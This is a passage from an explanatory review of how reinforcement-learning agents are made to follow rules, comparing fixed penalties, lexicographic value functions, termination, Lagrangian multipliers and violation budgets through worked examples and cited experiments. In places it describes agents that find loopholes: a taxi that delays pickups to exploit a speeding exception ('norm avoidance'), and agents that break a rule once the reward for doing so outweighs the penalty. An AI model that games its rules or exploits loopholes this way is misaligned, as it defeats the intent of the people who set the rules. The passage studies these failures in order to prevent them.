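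A further test supports the sparse-reward explanation. Li and colleagues kept both penalties and added 6 for each step towards the current goal and −6 for each step away from it. Task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0% with the fully connected network and from 16.0% to 54.7% with the convolutional one. The extra reward got the agents moving again but did not teach them the norms, as joint success did not improve consistently. It fell to 7.3% with the convolutional network and was 8.7% with the fully connected one.

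### How narrow the usable range can be

Studies of safe reinforcement learning also report that a small weight leaves violations and a large one ruins the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised task reward at weights up to 1 in a simple grid world, up to 10 in two other environments and up to 30 in the remaining two. A designer who reused the weight of 30 in the grid world would lose more than a quarter of the task reward.

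These differences partly reflect the units in which each environment measures cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent tries to visit as wide a variety of states as possible while avoiding holes. The paper shows that when a hole has a lower cost, the weight has to be higher to achieve similar results.

*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an example of a very narrow range. Its penalties have nothing to do with safety. They keep a network's value estimates consistent with one another while the agent learns from recorded data. But they enter the training objective as a weighted sum, and the weight matters a great deal:

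| Penalty weight | Success in a maze task | Success in a scene task | Success in a puzzle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| 2.5 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Only 2.5 worked on all three tasks, and a weight four times as large failed on every one.

The conflict between proof and practice is explicit in *PPO-EAL* (2026), a method for controlling robots that adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. Its main theorem requires this penalty to be large enough, but the researchers used a mild one in the experiments because training went more smoothly, and accepted that the constraint would hold only approximately. They then tried penalties up to 100 times as large on a four-legged robot. High values gave poor results, which they attribute to the way a large penalty can dominate each policy update, amplify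 estimation errors and make the agent overcorrect back and forth. They also left another setting unchanged that may have needed adjusting.

Changing the weight during training does not stop results from being sensitive to how it is set. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, raises the weight when violations exceed a limit and lowers it when they fall below. In tests of one such method, *CSPO* (2026) reports that a large initial weight often led to overly cautious policies, and a small one to long periods of violation. According to *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), results are also sensitive to how fast the weight changes. In *OSIL* (2026), where agents learn from recorded behaviour, an adaptive weight was sensitive too, but it consistently produced safer policies than a fixed one.

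A limit of zero is especially difficult for these methods. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) compares several methods on robot navigation tasks for which earlier work had allowed a cost of 25 per run. With a limit of 0, the Lagrangian methods could not achieve a reasonable task reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The update rule suggests why. The weight changes in proportion to

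(measured cost) − (limit),

and with a limit of 0 this can never be negative. Every accidental violation raises the weight, and nothing ever lowers it, so it can grow far beyond what the rule needs.

### The case for constraints over penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their argument concerns deep learning in general, and some parts of it apply to restraining bolts better than others.

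They first point out that sometimes no penalty weight produces the right solution. In their example, the designer wants to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is where sin(x) equals the limit. But minimising cos(x) + c × sin(x) always gives an endpoint of the range. If c is below 1, it gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and if c is above 1, it gives 0, which is stricter than necessary.

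This objection is weaker when a rule allows no violations. If the limit in the example is 0, the right answer is x = 0, and every c above 1 produces it. The objection matters for bolts when the designer wants to allow a certain rate of violations, such as one corridor trip in ten.

Their second argument is that tuning a weight takes repeated training runs. The designer cannot specify the desired level of compliance through a weight, so has to train a model, measure the result and try again. In one example, a search for a network with half its connections removed took seven complete training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%.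 A Lagrangian method reached the target with an accuracy of 84% for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, and added about 5% to the time for each run.

A bolt's designer usually has an easier target than exactly 70%, because in theory any weight above the threshold works. In practice, the agent stops learning if the weight is too large, and the designer knows neither the threshold nor this upper limit in advance. The Pac-Man search trained 500 agents for each set of norms to find a weight between the two.

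Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, that the remedies add settings to tune, and that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold later. They also accept that penalties are simple to use and often work well enough when an approximate result is acceptable.

Their third argument is about accountability, and it would hold even if tuning took no effort. Anyone can check whether a limit such as "no entries into the corridor" is met, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty relaxes the rule just as effectively but can look like routine tuning. If an engineer reduces the delivery robot's penalty from 5 to 4 to speed up training, the optimal policy changes from never using the corridor to using it on every trip, and the only record of the decision is the new number in a settings file.

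## Can a rule take priority without a weight?

A designer can put a rule ahead of the task without choosing a fixed penalty, but most methods need some other number, such as a tolerance or a limit on violations. That number is often easier to choose because it doesn't depend on the size of the task reward.

### Separate value functions

The agent that Alcaraz trains keeps two estimates for each action in each state. Q_R is the task reward it can expect, and Q_V is the expected sum of its violations, each counted as −1. The agent never adds the two, since no fixed penalty is enough when the task reward has no upper limit. To choose an action, it

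1. keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V, which have the fewest expected violations, and
2. takes the one with the highest Q_R among them.

Suppose that the delivery robot has to settle on one route for the whole run:

| Route | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| Closed corridor | −3.99 | 34.2 |
| Legal route | 0 | 14.9 |

The robot rules out the corridor in step 1 and takes the legal route. It would make the same choice even if the parcel reward were a million times larger, because step 1 doesn't use Q_R.

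Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, proves that the same policies minimise violations for any negative penalty. Changing the penalty from −1 to −50 multiplies every policy's violation value by 50 and leaves the policies' order unchanged. The theorem covers only violations. Neufeld also tests an agent that chooses by a weighted sum of its task and violation estimates, and this agent still needs a large enough weight on violations.

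The two-step choice works only if Q_R is computed for an agent that will keep choosing in the same way. Ordinary Q-learning computes values for an agent that will later take whichever action has the highest task value, even if it breaks the rule. Suppose the robot chooses one step at a time, and the mouth of the corridor is one step from the mail room. Moving to the mouth has a Q_V of 0, because the robot can still turn back. But Q-learning values the move as if the robot would then drive through. The robot goes to the mouth, refuses to enter, returns to the mail room and sets out for the mouth again, so it never delivers anything. If Q_R takes the refusal into account, the detour to the mouth is worth about 13.5, less than the legal route's 14.9, so the robot takes the legal route.

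Alcaraz tested the method with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi learned to earn 77 of a possible 79 points with no violations. In a version with no time penalty until the taxi had a passenger, it waited until evening to pick one up, because an exception allowed it to speed then. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Strict priority does not prevent it, because the taxi breaks no rule.

Neufeld used a small Pac-Man game with one ghost, which the agent was not supposed to eat. Strict priority and the weighted sum produced identical results, reducing ghosts eaten per game from 0.85 to 0.14. When a separate program also blocked forbidden moves during play, the same agents ate 0.001 ghosts per game and won more often. Most of the remaining violations were therefore avoidable, and the agents probably committed them because their estimates were inaccurate.

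### Estimates that almost tie

Two actions may both be free of violations, but after training their estimates might be −0.001 and −0.002. Step 1 then discards the second action, however much more task reward it would bring. Alcaraz therefore offers a version that keeps every action whose Q_V is within a tolerance δ of the best, as in this example:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
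| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority selects a. With δ = 0.3, the agent keeps a and c and selects c.

The tolerance brings back a trade-off, but it differs from the one a weight makes. With δ = 0.3, the agent accepts 0.2 expected violations for a task-reward gain of only 0.01, but refuses 0.4 for a gain of a million. The designer can therefore set δ without knowing how large the task rewards are. Strict priority keeps the car in the garage, but a tolerance lets it drive out if the extra risk is below δ.

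The allowance δ applies to each decision rather than to the whole run. In another test, the taxi could save time by cutting across a pavement. With δ = 1 it took the shortcut, committing one violation, while the strict agent did not. On a map with five such shortcuts, the same δ would permit all five. In general, the extra discounted violation can reach δ / (1 − γ), which is 30 for δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99.

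Alcaraz also suggests a relative tolerance, such as 10% of the difference between the best and worst Q_V. In the table that is 0.1, so the agent selects a. If the agent could also take an action with 10 expected violations, the tolerance would rise to 1 and the agent would select b, so an action it would never take would make it less careful.

### Ending the run at a violation

A designer can also enforce a rule by ending the run when the agent breaks it, so that the agent loses all later reward. If the run ends when the robot enters the corridor, the robot delivers nothing, and the corridor is worth 0, compared with 14.9 for the legal route. If parcels earn a thousand times as much, the loss is a thousand times as large, so the designer doesn't have to scale a penalty to the task.

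An agent that breaks the rule loses only the reward it could still have earned by obeying. If the merchant would have earned 30 more by obeying, it loses 30 by taking wood that gives an immediate reward of 50. Near the end of a run, the loss may be close to zero.

If later rewards are negative, ending the run benefits the agent, as in the four-state chain. Suppose the robot loses 1 at every step, a penalty many designers use to encourage speed. The endless legal route is then worth 14.9 − 19 = −4.1. Driving into the corridor at step 2 ends the run with a return of −1.9, so the optimal policy is to break the rule as soon as possible. The designer could add a penalty for ending the run, but would have to choose its size.

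Alcaraz finds the same flaw in a related idea, multiplying the reward by zero when the agent violates a norm. This raises a negative reward to zero. It also makes two violations no worse than one.

In the original restraining bolt experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues used constraint rewards and also reset the episode once the agent could no longer satisfy any formula. In Breakout, an agent that cleared the second column before the first therefore lost the reward for every brick still standing, so it had a reason to clear the columns in order even if the constraint reward was very small. The combination worked, but the experiments don't show whether the constraint reward would have been large enough without the resets.

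Resets also mean that a robot whose training runs always stop when it enters the corridor never learns what to do next. In a real building, someone could push the robot into the corridor, and the run wouldn't end there.

### Constraints as terminations

A method called constraints as terminations softens the sanction. A violation at some step multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ now stands for a probability of termination. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train a simulated spacecraft that grips a tumbling piece of debris with two arms and stops its rotation. For each constraint they calculate

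p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation of that constraint),

with the fraction capped at 1, and δ is the highest result across the constraints. The designer sets p separately for each constraint. It is 1 for a collision with the spacecraft's body and between 0.25 and 0.9 for everything else, which lets the agent recover from smaller violations and learn from them.

For the delivery robot, suppose that each entry has the same δ. A trip through the corridor takes 5 steps and multiplies later rewards by 1 − δ, while a legal trip takes 10 steps. The corridor is better only if

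(1 − δ) × γ⁵ > γ¹⁰,

which means that δ is below 1 − γ⁵, or about 0.23. The reward per parcel cancels out, and so does the number of trips. A fine would have to change with both.

A large reward can still lead the agent to break the rule if the agent can get that reward only by breaking it. Suppose one parcel of medicine is worthless unless it arrives within 5 steps, and all the others are ordinary. With δ = 0.9, the robot enters the corridor if the medicine is worth more than about 100. A higher δ raises this threshold, but only δ = 1 keeps the robot out of the corridor however much the medicine is worth.

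Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues identified another weak point in the calculation of δ in their own task. The spacecraft's body should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while its arms hold the debris, but on the approach it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds that limit by 0.09. If the same constraint applies throughout, 0.09 becomes the largest recent violation. A harmful drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during capture is then a ninth of that maximum, and with p = 0.25 the termination probability is only 0.03.

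They solved this with two constraints, a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies only while the arms touch the debris. The strict one has its own maximum and a p of 0.5, so the same drift gives a δ of about 0.5. The trained spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. All the terms in its reward are zero or positive, so the spacecraft could never benefit from ending a run.

Because δ is the highest result rather than the sum, a designer can add constraints without making the total sanction overwhelming. But an agent that is already violating one constraint can break a milder one at the same step without adding to the sanction.

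### A weight that adjusts during training

With the Lagrangian method, the designer sets a limit on violations and the training program finds the weight. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to rules in temporal logic, using automata that report a cost when the agent breaks a rule. After each round of training, the program updates the weight λ, known as a multiplier, by

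λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d)),

where d is the limit and α sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose the cost is the delivery robot's discounted violation count, with d = 0.1, α = 0.5 and λ starting at 0, and the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. It uses the corridor at first, so the cost is 3.99 and λ rises by about 1.9 per update. After three updates λ is 5.8, above the threshold of 4.83, and the robot switches to the legal route. The cost is now 0, so λ falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below the threshold and the robot returns to the corridor. After that, the robot uses the corridor in about one update out of 40. The average cost over training is 0.1, exactly the limit, but each policy either uses the corridor on every trip or never does. Which policy the designer gets depends on when training stops.

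Zhang and colleagues restrict λ to a range from 0 to a finite maximum Λ in their convergence proof, which makes the multiplier a finite weight again. If each parcel earns 100, the robot's threshold for leaving the corridor is 48.3. If Λ is 20, λ rises to 20 and stays there, and the robot keeps using the corridor although the cost is far above the limit. Without a cap, λ would eventually pass 48.3, but it would grow forever if no policy could meet the limit.

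The proof bounds how far training is, on average, from a point where neither the policy nor λ would change further, but it does not guarantee that the agent will meet the limit. The bound for λ includes a term about as large as the largest possible gap between cost and limit, and this term doesn't shrink with more training.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs per setting. The collision rate was 0.262 for ordinary PPO and 0.143 for the version with a limit of 0.02, although results varied by about 0.11 between runs for both. However, the new version had more collisions, 154 compared with 8 for ordinary PPO. In a second environment, where a robot moves between coloured zones, the new method hit walls in 4.3% to 4.7% of cases, no better than the 3.7% for ordinary PPO.

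The results for different limits in CARLA show how loosely the limit controlled what the agent learned:

| Limit d | Average cost | Final λ | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.229 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.273 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.395 |

The agents met only the two loosest limits. With a limit of 0.02, the final cost was more than 12 times the limit, but the multiplier λ had reached only 0.03, so it may not have had time to grow. The designer also still chooses by hand a fixed weight for each rule, which determines the cost of breaking it.

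### A penalty that starts when a budget runs out

In Sauté, the agent begins each run with a violation budget d. Each violation reduces the budget by its cost, and the agent's state includes the amount left. While the budget is zero or more, the agent receives the ordinary task reward. Once the budget is below zero, the agent instead receives −n at every step, where n is a large number.

If the delivery robot's budget is zero, a single entry into the corridor replaces all its later rewards with −n. When task rewards are never negative, any positive n is enough to keep the robot out, whatever a parcel is worth. If the robot also loses 1 per step, n has to be large enough that the robot doesn't gain by ending deliveries to escape that loss, but 0.2 is enough. Once the budget is gone, nothing deters the robot from further violations, just as nothing does under a continuing fine.

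When outcomes are random, the size of n matters again. Under any finite penalty, an agent will take a shortcut if the probability of overspending the budget is small enough compared with the gain. The method's guarantee therefore holds only in the limit, as n approaches infinity.

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to language models in *The Weakest Link*. They train a small student model to solve problems using text to which a larger teacher model assigns a high enough probability. A correct final answer earns 1. Throughout the student's text, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the words so far must stay above a set level, such as 1/4. If it falls below that level, the student receives −n. They limit the mean because a limit on the product of the probabilities would favour short answers. The text so far determines whether the student has broken the limit,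 so the student needs no extra input to track how close it is.

They prove two results for a bounded task reward. The optimal value converges as n grows, and if the limiting problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, this policy satisfies the constraint with probability one. A finite value requires a policy that is certain to stay within the budget. The robot on the wet floor has no such policy if its budget is zero, so the theorem helps no more there than an infinite penalty does.

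The experiments used n = 20, so the theorem does not apply directly. If the penalty applies once, a student choosing between an answer that is certainly wrong and a correct one that might break the limit should accept any risk of breaking it below 1 in 21.

Zimmer and colleagues also prove that no fixed weight on the costs can always replace their constraint. In their example, the average cost must never exceed 1, and two answers have the same total cost of 2. The first has costs of 1 and 1. The second has costs of 2 and 0, so it breaks the limit at the first step, but it earns slightly more reward. A weight on the total cost subtracts the same amount from both answers, so it always favours the second. A restraining bolt's rewards can depend on history, so it could avoid this problem by penalising the moment when the average crosses the limit. The penalty would only have to exceed the difference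 in reward.

The budget worked better than a fixed weight in one set of tests on school mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of answers for which the teacher's average probability never fell below 1/2:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers within the test limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76.2% | 1.0% |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed weight of 0.01 | 70.7% | 83.8% |
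| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| Budget: average of at least 1/4 | 76.1% | 83.9% |
| Budget: average of at least 1/2 | 73.0% | 60.4% |
| Budget: average of at least 3/4 | 67.4% | 86.3% |

The loosest budget barely lowered accuracy, while a fixed weight with similar compliance lowered it by more than five percentage points. But the strictest budget lowered it by almost nine, so the designer still has to choose between accuracy and compliance, by setting the budget instead of a weight.

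During training, the students met the constraint almost every time. On new problems, students trained with the loosest budget stayed within the test limit in just over 80% of answers in two sets of tests, and in 57% in a third. So a penalty that works in training doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule in new situations.
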